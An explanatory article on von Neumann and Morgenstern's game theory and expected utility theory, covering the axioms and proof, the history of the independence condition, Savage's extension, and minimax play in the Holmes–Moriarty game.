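# Von Neumann–Morgenstern Game Theory and Expected Utility as a Formalization of Rational Choice

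## What problem did von Neumann and Morgenstern try to solve in 1944?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. Expected utility theory is an account of choice under risk. It says that a person gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (1902–1977) combined the two theories in one book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists later took these theories as the standard meaning of "rational choice". The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *John von Neumann* notes that game theory then spread from economics to law, political science and sociology.

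Economists had long described consumers as seeking the most satisfaction and business owners as seeking the most profit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept that starting point but objected that nobody had turned it into an exact description of even a few typical cases, such as barter between two people, bilateral monopoly (one seller facing one buyer), duopoly (two sellers), or oligopoly (a handful of sellers).

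### Why the reasoning goes in a circle

Economists before 1944 had trouble with situations in which a few people affect one another and know it. They understood two simpler cases fairly well. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, knows his tastes, tools and soil, and can use ordinary mathematics to find the plan that gives him the most. The weather may surprise him, but it doesn't depend on what he plans. A wheat farmer among thousands has a problem nearly as simple, because no single farmer's harvest moves the price and each can take it as given.

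Suppose two firms draw mineral water from neighbouring springs at no cost. Each decides how many barrels to bring to market, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of barrels. If the first firm expects its rival to bring 50 barrels, its best choice is 25, which sell at $25 each. If it expects 20, its best choice is 40. Against a rival's quantity *r*, the most profitable quantity is (100 − *r*)/2. So the first firm cannot work out its best quantity until it knows *r*, and the second firm likewise needs to know the first firm's quantity. Better market research would not help, because each firm is trying to forecast a decision that itself depends on the other firm's forecast.

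Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, studied such a pair of springs in 1838. He looked for quantities at which both formulas hold at once, which here means 33⅓ barrels each and about $1,111 for each firm. Cournot assumed that each seller treats the other's quantity as fixed, which a seller who thinks about the rival has reason to doubt. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that sellers who set prices instead of quantities would undercut each other until the price fell to cost. Cournot's calculation also leaves out the possibility of a deal. If the two firms agreed to bring 25 barrels each, each would earn $1,250, but each would then be tempted to bring 37 or 38 and earn about $1,400 at the other's expense. Economists had several answers for particular markets, each based on a guess about what one seller assumes about another, but they lacked a general theory from which the right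 assumption would follow.

### How the book came about

Part of the missing theory already existed in papers about parlour games. Games like poker seemed a poor subject for mathematics because players choose freely at every move and respond to earlier moves. Mathematicians can avoid this difficulty by imagining that every player settles in advance on a complete plan, with an instruction for every position that could come up. The game then reduces to each player choosing one plan. The French mathematician Émile Borel had described such plans in short notes from 1921 onwards and had considered choosing among them at random, so History of Information's *Von Neumann & Morgenstern Issue "The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior"* goes too far in crediting von Neumann with inventing game theory single-handedly in the 1920s. Borel solved some small games but doubted that a solution existed in general.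 In 1928, von Neumann proved that one exists for every finite game between two players with directly opposed interests, a result now known as the minimax theorem.

Few economists had read either man. Borel's notes appeared in English only in 1953. Kuhn and Tucker (1958), in *John von Neumann's work in the theory of games and mathematical economics*, list the translation and a comment on it that von Neumann published the same year. Their bibliography also includes Ernst Zermelo's 1912 lecture on chess and set theory, so von Neumann was not the first mathematician to study games seriously.

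Morgenstern came to the problem through economics. Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* treats him in his Vienna years as a dissenting Austrian economist, and much of his dissent concerned foresight. Theorists of economic equilibrium (a state in which everybody's plans fit together) often assumed that people foresee the future correctly. Morgenstern argued, in a 1928 book and a 1935 article, that this assumption hides a circularity. To forecast correctly, I must predict your behaviour, which depends on your forecast of mine, and so on without end. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes trying to outguess Professor Moriarty, but he had no way to end the regress. After he presented the argument in Vienna, the mathematician Eduard Čech told him that von Neumann's 1928 paper dealt with the same question.

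Morgenstern left Austria in 1938 and joined the Princeton faculty, as Austria in USA's *Oskar Morgenstern* records. Von Neumann had been at the Institute for Advanced Study, in the same town, since 1933. The two then began to collaborate, planning a short paper that grew into a book. The mathematics was von Neumann's, and historians have often wondered what Morgenstern contributed. The encyclopedia entry *Morgenstern, Oskar* repeats a story, which it calls unverified, that von Neumann said he would never have written the book without him. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics credits Morgenstern with convincing von Neumann that the theory of games applied to economics.

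### What the book set out to do, and what it contains

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to find mathematically complete principles that define rational behaviour for the people in an economy, and to derive from them how such people act. A complete theory has to specify what a participant should do in every situation they may meet. They also hoped to establish that typical economic problems are "strictly identical" with suitable games of strategy.

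Many social scientists doubted that mathematics could be applied to human beings, whose motives nobody can measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that before there was a mathematical theory of heat, physicists were less able to measure heat than economists already were to measure prices and interest rates. Exact measurement of energy and temperature came out of the theory afterwards. They also wrote that mathematical economists of their day stated problems too vaguely, had too few facts, and often only counted equations and unknowns or translated prose into symbols. They doubted that borrowing calculus from physics would be enough. Newton's mechanics had needed new mathematics, and they thought a science of society might need mathematical discoveries of similar importance.

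Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected no universal system of economics in their lifetimes, and they set aside questions such as how to stabilise employment, which they thought nobody could yet answer scientifically. They believed a young theory should start with cases so simple that the answer was never in doubt, move on to harder ones, and reach genuine prediction last. This explains why so much of their economics book deals with games. They write in the preface to the first edition that the applications to games serve at least as much to corroborate the theory as to investigate the games.

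Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book ran to 625 pages (Copeland, 1945), and only a small part of it dealt with utility. The idea that people maximize average utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the 1944 version as formally identical to his. Unlike Bernoulli, von Neumann and Morgenstern tried to derive the idea from axioms about a person's preferences among risky options. The proof appeared in 1947, as an appendix to the second edition.

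Two chapters then deal with two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most of the rest concerns larger groups. Von Neumann and Morgenstern give separate chapters to games with three, four, and five or more players, because a third player makes it possible for two to join forces against one. They ask how much every possible coalition could secure if everyone outside combined against it, and then study how the members might share the proceeds.

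Suppose three people divide a dollar by majority vote, so any two of them can take all of it. If Ann and Bob agree on 50 cents each, Carol can offer Ann 60 cents and keep 40, and both of them prefer that to the first deal. Bob can then offer Carol more than 40 cents, and the bargaining never settles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a set of divisions instead of a single one. Here one such set contains the three even splits between two people, with nothing for the third. No two people would both gain by moving from one of these splits to another. From any other division of the dollar, some two people would both gain by moving to one of them. The theory does not determine which pair will form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left that to custom, which they called a standard of behaviour, and this may disappoint a reader who hoped for a complete account of rational conduct.

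The last chapters extend the method to games in which the total to be shared can grow or shrink, which covers most of economic life. Von Neumann and Morgenstern add a fictitious player who loses whatever the real players jointly win, so that gains and losses always sum to zero. They defined solutions for such games, but one game could have a great many, which limited their use. The claim in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics that they were unable to offer solutions is a little harsh.

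### The vocabulary

Most game theory terms can be explained with two ice-cream sellers who must each set up for the day at either the station or the beach. The sellers are the *players*, though a player can also be a firm, a government or anyone else who makes choices. An *outcome* is a full description of the results that matter to the players. If the sellers care only about sales, an outcome is how much each of them sells.

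A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability; the probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. For example, opening a stall is a lottery when the chance of sun is three in four. A *preference relation* is the set of an agent's judgements that one option is at least as good as another. An agent who judges the stall and a day in the office each at least as good as the other is indifferent between them. An agent who judges the stall at least as good as the office, but not the reverse, strictly prefers the stall. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a sunny day has utility 8 and a wet one has utility 4, the stall's expected utility is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7.

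A *payoff* is the utility a player gets from an outcome of the game. It need not equal money, since a seller might care about the sea view or about a rival's misfortune. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mostly put this complication aside. They assumed that everyone wants money, that money can pass freely from one person to another, and that it coincides with utility, and they called this standpoint "mainly opportunistic". With the same simplification, suppose the station brings in $120 a day and the beach $80, and that two sellers at the same place split the takings. A *payoff table* sets this out, with the first seller's payoff written first:

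| | Second seller at the station | Second seller at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First seller at the station | 60, 60 | 120, 80 |
| First seller at the beach | 80, 120 | 40, 40 |

The circle is visible here too: each seller wants to be wherever the other is not.

A *game tree* also shows the order of moves. Suppose the first seller sets up at dawn and the second arrives later and sees where. The tree splits into two branches where the first seller chooses, and each branch splits in two where the second chooses, giving four ends, each with its payoffs. A *strategy* is a full plan for what a player will do in every situation that may arise in the game. The first seller has two strategies. The second has four: always the station, always the beach, the same place as the first seller, or the other place. The payoff table therefore has two rows and four columns. If the second seller cannot see where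 the first has gone, the last two plans cannot be used, and the small table above is the right one. A player may also use a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing among such plans at random.

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Two people playing cards for money are in a zero-sum game if each cares only about the money and values every dollar equally. The ice-cream sellers' game is not zero-sum, because together they take in $200 if they separate but only $80 if they both go to the beach.

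In a *cooperative game* the players can make agreements that someone will enforce. The sellers could sign a contract under which one takes the station and pays the other $20, leaving each with $100. In a *noncooperative game* no one enforces agreements, so players can rely on a promise only if keeping it is in the promiser's interest. The mathematician John Nash introduced these terms in the early 1950s, but the distinction already applies to the two owners of the springs. Their deal to bring 25 barrels each works if a court upholds it, but without a court each has a reason to cheat.

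### Advice or description?

A theory of rational choice can be *normative*, an account of how people should choose, or *descriptive*, an account of how they do choose. Different evidence counts against each. If most schoolchildren get a long division wrong, their mistakes are evidence against a psychologist's prediction that they would get it right, but not against arithmetic. Similarly, if a seller goes to the beach when she knows her rival is already there, her choice is a mistake according to the normative theory and evidence against the descriptive one. A defender of the theory can always reply that the table had her payoffs wrong, perhaps because she likes the company there, but this reply protects the theory by making it rule out fewer choices.

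The 1944 book can be read as both advice and description. Its principles define what is rational, which sounds like advice, but von Neumann and Morgenstern start from common experience of how people behave and say that a theory's real success lies in prediction. Morgenstern returned to the question late in life, in a 1972 article that the HET Website lists as "Descriptive, Predictive and Normative Theory".

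In games the two readings are hard to separate. Crusoe can follow good advice whatever other people are like, but a player's best strategy depends on what the others will do. Advice to one player therefore needs a description of the rest, and the simplest description is that they follow the same advice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that a set of rules might be best for everyone if everyone follows it, yet leave a player vulnerable when somebody does not. They wanted rules of rational behaviour that also covered play against irrational opponents.

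## What does the expected utility theorem prove?

Game theory needs payoffs that people can average, because a player who uses a mixed strategy, or faces someone who does, is choosing among lotteries. Ranking lotteries by average payoff makes no sense if the payoffs only record an order, and by the early 1940s most economists thought that was all utility numbers did. Suppose Nora prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe this ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 1. An even chance of the concert or home averages 2 on the first set, which ties with the film, and 5.5 on the second, which beats it. Nora's ranking of the three evenings doesn't determine which set is right.

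Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by also considering her preferences among lotteries. They proved that if those preferences obey certain axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the probability-weighted averages of these numbers rank all the lotteries as she does. Her preferences leave very little freedom in choosing the numbers.

### The four axioms

Write *L* ≽ *M* when lottery *L* is at least as good as lottery *M*, *L* ≻ *M* for strict preference, and *L* ∼ *M* for indifference. The expression *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* stands for a lottery that gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise. In their modern form the axioms are:

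- Completeness: for any *L* and *M*, either *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*, or both.
- Transitivity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*.
- Continuity: if *L* ≽ *M* ≽ *N*, there is a probability *p* at which *M* ∼ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N*.
- Independence: for any *N* and any *p* above 0 and up to 1, *L* ≽ *M* exactly when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≽ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*.

Completeness excludes people who find two options impossible to compare, though many critics think a rational person may do so. Transitivity excludes preferences that run in a circle. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it is intolerable. A person who would not accept any risk of death for a dollar violates this axiom, but people who cross a busy road to save a dollar apparently do not.

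The theorem depends most on the independence axiom. Suppose a coin toss gives you *N* on tails and either *L* or *M* on heads, whichever you chose beforehand. Under independence, if you prefer *L* to *M*, you also choose *L* here, whatever *N* is.

The notation contains a further assumption, that a 50% chance of a 50% chance of the concert is the same lottery as a 25% chance of it. The theory therefore cannot represent someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this and thought that a special pleasure in gambling could not be described at this level without contradiction.

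### The theorem and its proof

Take a finite list of outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. Preferences among the lotteries over them satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that a lottery with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ is at least as good as one with probabilities *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ if and only if

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ) ≥ *q*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *q*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

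The expected utility theorem is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing some numerical function. The converse, that ranking lotteries by their average utility satisfies the axioms, is easy to show. Someone who ranks lotteries this way can compare any two of them and never has circular preferences, and whatever two mixtures have in common cancels out of the comparison. Proving that the axioms imply such a ranking takes four steps.

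We can rank the outcomes from worst to best because preferences are complete and transitive. Call the best *b* and the worst *w*, and assume *b* ≻ *w*, since otherwise the person is indifferent to everything and any constant works as *u*. Let *B*(*p*) be the gamble that gives *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise.

Next, a higher chance of *b* is always better. For any *p* above 0, *B*(*p*) is *w* with a share *p* replaced by *b*. Since *b* ≻ *w*, independence implies *B*(*p*) ≻ *w*. Now take any *q* smaller than *p*. Mixing *B*(*p*) with *w*, with a weight of *q*/*p* on *B*(*p*), gives *B*(*q*). Mixing *B*(*p*) with itself in the same proportion gives *B*(*p*). Since *B*(*p*) ≻ *w*, independence implies *B*(*p*) ≻ *B*(*q*).

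By continuity, for each outcome *x*ᵢ there is a probability *p* such that the agent is indifferent between *x*ᵢ and a gamble that gives *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise. The previous step implies that there is only one such *p*, so we can define *u*(*x*ᵢ) = *p*. The best outcome then has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

Finally, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with the gamble between *b* and *w* that the person likes equally well. By independence, each replacement leaves the person indifferent between the old lottery and the new one. Once only *b* and *w* remain, the total probability of *b* is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ), which is the original lottery's expected utility. Since the person prefers a higher chance of *b*, they rank lotteries by expected utility.

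Nora can serve as an example. The concert is her best outcome and home her worst, so they get 1 and 0. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain film and a gamble with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of home. Then the film gets 0.7. Here are three lotteries:

| Lottery | Concert | Film | Home | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| B | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.56 |
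| C | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.65 |

The 0.56 comes from replacing the film in B with the gamble that ties with it. Nora then has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance of the concert and a 44% chance of home, which is worse than the 60% chance of the concert in A. She ranks C above A and A above B. Her ranking of the three evenings and the single number 0.7 determine how she ranks every lottery over them. For her, a 10-point rise in the chance of the film always makes up for a 7-point fall in the chance of the concert (home loses the other 3 points), whatever her initial chances. If she picks B over A, she has either broken an axiom or changed her mind.

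### What the numbers permit

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Let *v* be any other function whose averages reproduce Nora's ranking. She is indifferent between the film and the 70% gamble, so *v*(film) must equal 0.7 × *v*(concert) + 0.3 × *v*(home). If she puts home at 20 and the concert at 100, the film must be at 76. The same reasoning applies to any outcome, so Nora can choose only the zero and the unit of the scale, and every acceptable function has the form *v* = *au* + *c*, where *a* is positive.

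Temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit have the same freedom, and psychologists call them interval scales. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* places the interval scale between the ordinal scale, where any numbers in the right order will do, and the ratio scale, where the zero is fixed, as it is for length. On an interval scale, ratios of differences are meaningful. The difference between home and film is 7/3 times the difference between film and concert, whether we use Nora's first numbers (0.7 and 0.3) or her second (56 and 24). But we can't say that the concert is 1.4 times as good as the film, just as we can't say that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C.

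The theorem also doesn't let us compare utilities between people. Suppose there is one concert ticket, and whoever misses out sees the film. Omar's utilities are 1 for the concert, 0.4 for the film and 0 for home, so he gains 0.6 from the ticket, while Nora gains 0.3. We can't conclude that Omar should have it, because multiplying all of Nora's utilities by ten describes her preferences equally well and raises her gain to 3. We could insist that everyone's scale run from 0 to 1, but that is a moral judgement that the distance from worst to best counts equally for everybody, and nothing in the theorem supports it.

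### What the theorem leaves open

In this theory, the concert has more utility for Nora because she prefers it, so its utility doesn't explain her preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

Earlier writers had gone in the opposite direction. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023), describes a coin game that the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer put to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1728. The game pays one écu if the first tails comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on. The average payment is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Cramer suggested that the value of money might grow only as the square root of the amount, which would make the game worth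 just under 3 écus. He guessed how much people value money and assumed that they should average those values. The 1944 theory derives both the values and the averaging from preferences among gambles.

Since *u* summarizes Nora's preferences, the proof does not imply that she calculates anything or has a quantity of satisfaction in her head. It doesn't imply that she is selfish either, because an outcome can include what happens to other people. Philosophers such as David Lewis have read the theory as a formal version of the everyday idea that desires and beliefs together produce decisions. Moscati doubts that utilities can be read as desires and treats the theory as an "as-if" model, in which people may choose as if they were maximizing average utility without actually doing so.

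The theorem also doesn't show that anyone should obey the axioms, only that people whose preferences satisfy them can be described as maximizing expected utility. Someone who rejects the independence axiom can therefore accept every line of the proof. Showing that rational people must obey the axioms requires a separate argument, such as the claim that people who violate them will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

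How much the axioms exclude depends on how we describe the outcomes. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. This violates independence, which implies that if she is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, she should be equally happy with a coin toss between them. We can rescue the axiom by treating "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Benjamin gets it because his mother picked him". That seems reasonable, since she cares about fairness.

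If outcomes can always be redescribed in this way, however, no behaviour violates the axioms and the theory excludes nothing. A man who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples breaks transitivity, unless "an apple when I could have had a banana" and "an apple when I could have had cherries" count as different outcomes. Somebody has to decide which differences a reasonable person may care about, and the axioms don't settle which. Detailed descriptions also create strange lotteries. The mother would have to rank a lottery that is certain to result in "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss", although a fair toss could have given the treat to Abigail.

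### Was utility measurable again?

Economists in the late nineteenth century mostly thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction that could in principle be counted in units. From about 1900, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and his followers showed that they could explain consumers' choices with rankings alone, and the units came to seem embarrassing. Pareto also considered people who could compare steps, judging for instance that moving from one basket of goods to a second is a bigger improvement than moving from the second to a third. Such judgements would determine utility numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, but many economists doubted that people could make them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that preferences among lotteries determine the numbers to the same extent. Many readers concluded that they had brought back the old measurable utility.

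*Measuring Utility* (Moscati 2018) finds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's book left ambiguous how their *u* relates to the utility that economists had earlier used for choices without risk. The two can differ. Suppose a woman would enjoy a second $500 exactly as much as the first, but dislikes gambling, and is indifferent between $500 for certain and a 70% chance of $1,000. If we set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $1,000 at 1, her *u* for $500 is 0.7, although her enjoyment of the money would put it at 0.5. Her *u* combines her liking for money with her dislike of risk, and we can't separate them using her choices among gambles.

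Between 1952 and 1955 Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage, Robert Strotz, Armen Alchian and Daniel Ellsberg settled the question, at least for most economists, by changing what they meant by measurement. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens had argued in 1946 that to measure is to assign numbers to things according to a rule. On this view utility is measurable if the numbers can be found by a definite procedure and help predict choices. Strotz, whom Lenfant quotes, wrote that "measurement is always invented and never discovered". Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had already tried such a procedure in an experiment they ran in 1948–49 and published in 1951. They fixed the probability of losing a bet, varied the prize until a subject was indifferent between betting and not betting, and calculated utilities from the answers.

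Utility had become measurable in the way temperature is, but the numbers measured preferences among gambles, so economists still could not use them to add up happiness across a population. Moscati thinks the new view of measurement explains why economists could keep using rankings for ordinary consumption and expected utility for risk with little further dispute.

### The missing axiom

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* does not state the independence condition, even in its third edition of 1953. The omission caused much confusion in the late 1940s, because economists could see that anyone who maximizes expected utility must satisfy the condition. Fishburn and Wakker trace how economists found it in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*.

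Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied their axioms to "utilities" rather than directly to lotteries. These utilities are best understood as indifference classes, each containing all the lotteries that a person finds equally good. They then mixed these classes as if they were lotteries, which only makes sense if it doesn't matter which member of a class we use. Mixing classes therefore assumes independence, the condition that if *P* ∼ *P*′, then *pP* + (1 − *p*)*Q* ∼ *pP*′ + (1 − *p*)*Q*.

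Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the operation to adding masses. If you put two bricks on a scale and swap one for another of equal mass, the reading does not change. Physicists have checked this. As Fishburn and Wakker point out, the corresponding claim about preferences has no such support, and experiments have gone against it. The 1944 mathematics was correct, but its most disputable assumption was hidden in the choice of objects.

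Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, worked this out in 1949, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash were the first to publish the axiom, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed it as new. Drawing on letters and interviews, Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) argue that Nash probably found it independently, while Marschak's version grew out of discussions with colleagues. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud published an explanation of where von Neumann and Morgenstern had implicitly assumed it. Several later writers credited the axiom to Paul Samuelson, partly because an editor's note in *Econometrica* had done so.

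### How Samuelson and Savage changed their minds

Samuelson, an economist at MIT, was at first one of the theory's harshest critics. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) reports that he wrote three papers against it between mid-April and early May 1950. He had studied a similar condition in the theory of consumption, where it is plainly too strong. If your utility from a basket of goods were a sum of separate amounts, one for each good, a left shoe would be worth the same to you whether or not you had the right one. He saw no reason why the value of a lottery should be such a sum.

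From May 1950 Samuelson debated expected utility theory by letter with Savage, Marschak, Friedman and William Baumol. Friedman and Savage had argued in 1948 that a utility curve that bends one way for small sums and the other way for large ones could explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Samuelson was unimpressed and, according to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post based on Moscati's article, thought one could learn as much about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal.

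Friedman and Savage had claimed that a weaker condition was enough: a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. Samuelson convinced Savage that it was not. Under the weaker condition, Nora could trade chances of the film for chances of the concert at one rate when her prospects are good and at another when they are poor, so no single number for the film would fit all her choices. Savage, in turn, persuaded Samuelson that independence was a reasonable requirement for a rational person. He began with a bookmaker's argument that someone who violates the axiom would accept a set of bets sure to lose money.

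Samuelson later preferred a different reason, that the prizes in a lottery are mutually exclusive. A right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable to someone who gets both, but a person who wins one prize in a lottery never gets the other, so neither prize can affect the other's value. This answers his original objection well, but it is a weaker answer to Machina's mother, who cares that the other child had a chance even though that child ended up with nothing.

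By 1952 Samuelson firmly supported expected utility. At a conference in Paris that May, he, Savage, Friedman and Marschak defended it against the French economist Maurice Allais, who had constructed choices in which many people violate independence. Allais's examples are now famous but received little attention at first. In October *Econometrica* published a symposium on the independence axiom, and Moscati dates the theory's emergence as the standard economic model of choice under risk to these two events. The agreement was mainly about what rational people would do, since there was very little evidence on what people actually did. Independence may not have been the only axiom at stake in Paris, and *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests shifting that debate to transitivity and to the principle that only the probabilities of the outcomes should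 matter.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities were given, as they are for a fair coin, but nobody is given the probability that a rival firm will fail or that an operation will succeed. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage removed this assumption. His agent chooses among *acts*, and an act specifies what happens in each possible state of the world. If you carry an umbrella, for example, you have the burden of carrying it whatever the weather, and it keeps you dry if it rains. In place of independence, Savage used the *sure-thing principle*, under which a choice between two acts does not depend on the states where both have the same result. A businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans win the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats win, should buy it without waiting for the result. By itself, as Fishburn and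 Wakker explain, the principle yields only a sum with a separate value function for each state, and these functions need not be related. Savage added axioms under which a prize is worth the same in every state and the agent can divide the world into events as unlikely as she likes. If she would rather bet $100 on rain than on a home win for the local team, she treats rain as more likely, and enough comparisons of this kind determine exact probabilities. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all his axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, with a single probability for every event and utilities that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The probabilities are her own, so two people who satisfy every axiom can disagree completely about the chance of rain.

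## What is rational play against another rational player?

Morgenstern had earlier used Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty as an example of two people endlessly trying to predict each other. In 1944, he and von Neumann modeled it as a game and solved it.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Holmes boards a train in London that stops at Canterbury and then goes on to Dover, where he can leave for the Continent. As it pulls out, he sees Moriarty on the platform and assumes Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. Each man has to decide where to get off without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same station, Moriarty kills Holmes. If Holmes goes to Dover and Moriarty gets off at Canterbury, Holmes escapes abroad. If they do the reverse, Holmes survives but is still in England. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty the payoffs below, and Holmes gets the same numbers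 with the opposite sign.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes leaves at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty leaves at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Any definite plan fails if the other man guesses it. Suppose instead that Moriarty chooses at random, going to Dover with probability *q*. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty averages 100*q* − 50(1 − *q*), or 150*q* − 50. If Holmes leaves at Canterbury, Moriarty averages 100 − 100*q*. The first average rises with *q* and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at *q* = 0.6. Moriarty then averages 40 wherever Holmes gets off.

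Holmes can do the same calculation. If he goes to Dover with probability *p*, Moriarty averages 100*p* by going to Dover and 100 − 150*p* by leaving at Canterbury. Holmes wants the higher of these to be as low as possible, which happens at *p* = 0.4. So he should leave at Canterbury with probability 0.6, and Moriarty then averages 40 whatever he does. Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40, and Holmes can keep him from averaging more, so 40 is the *value* of the game.

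If both men play this way, they meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares this with each man tossing a fair coin, which gives Holmes a 50% chance of dying, and treats the coin as the worse option for him. But on the payoffs in the table, two fair coins give Moriarty an average of only 37.5. Holmes should still avoid the coin, because if Moriarty works out that he is tossing one, Moriarty can go to Dover for certain and average 50.

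In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that this complete victory is somewhat misleading, since Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when he leaves London. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, objects that 48% is a chance before the journey and that afterwards Holmes is either alive or dead. He takes the footnote as evidence that they had not fully absorbed their own theory, but this evidence is weak because the footnote may be a joke. He is right that Doyle's ending is consistent with the theory, under which it has a probability of 36%, more than any of the other three outcomes.

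### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 guarantees such a value in every finite two-person zero-sum game. Let *A*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average payoff when the players use the mixed strategies *x* and *y*. The *minimax theorem* is that

max over *x* of [min over *y* of *A*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *A*(*x*, *y*)].

The left side is the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest ceiling that the second player can impose on the first player's average. A guarantee can't exceed a ceiling, so the left side is never larger than the right. The hard part is proving that the two are always equal, which Borel had doubted.

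They need not be equal if the players cannot randomize. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, uses a penalty kick as an example, with invented but plausible numbers of goals in ten attempts:

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick to the right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kick to the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kick to the left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

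A kicker who always picks the same spot can guarantee only 5 goals, and a keeper who always makes the same choice can guarantee conceding no more than 8. If both instead choose left and right with probability 5/12 each and the middle with probability 1/6, the kicker can guarantee an average of about 7.2 goals, and the keeper can hold the average to the same number.

The theorem ends the circle of guesses because Holmes no longer needs to forecast anything. He can find his probabilities from the payoff table alone, and he could even announce them to Moriarty, as long as he hid the result of the draw. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted this kind of objectivity, where an umpire could explain the right strategy to the players whatever they believed about one another.

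Playing safe can mean failing to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If Moriarty foolishly goes to Dover every time, Holmes could reduce Moriarty's payoff to 0 by leaving at Canterbury, but keeping to his safe 40–60 mixture still gives Moriarty an average of 40.

### When interests are not opposed

Holmes is right to prepare for the worst because the worst outcome for him is the best for Moriarty. Most rivals are not trying to do as much harm as possible. For example, each of the two ice-cream sellers earns $120 at the station or $80 at the beach if alone there, and they split that amount if they choose the same place. By the same method as before, either seller can guarantee an average of $72 by going to the station with probability 0.4. But if one does this, the other would average $96 by always going to the station. The first seller can work that out too, so each is again left guessing what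 the other will do.

With three or more players, the minimax theorem still gives the total that each coalition can secure against everybody else, but it doesn't determine how the members will share it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer is now called a *stable set*, and the set they proposed for Ann, Bob and Carol's dollar is an example. One division *dominates* another if some coalition can enforce the first and every member of that coalition gets more from it than from the second. A set of divisions is stable if no division in the set dominates another in the set, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

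Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped to find a stable set in every game, but they proved that one exists only for some kinds of games, including all games with three players. Even a three-player game can have more than one stable set. When the players divide a dollar, the three even splits form one stable set. Another gives Carol 10 cents and contains every way for Ann and Bob to divide the other 90.

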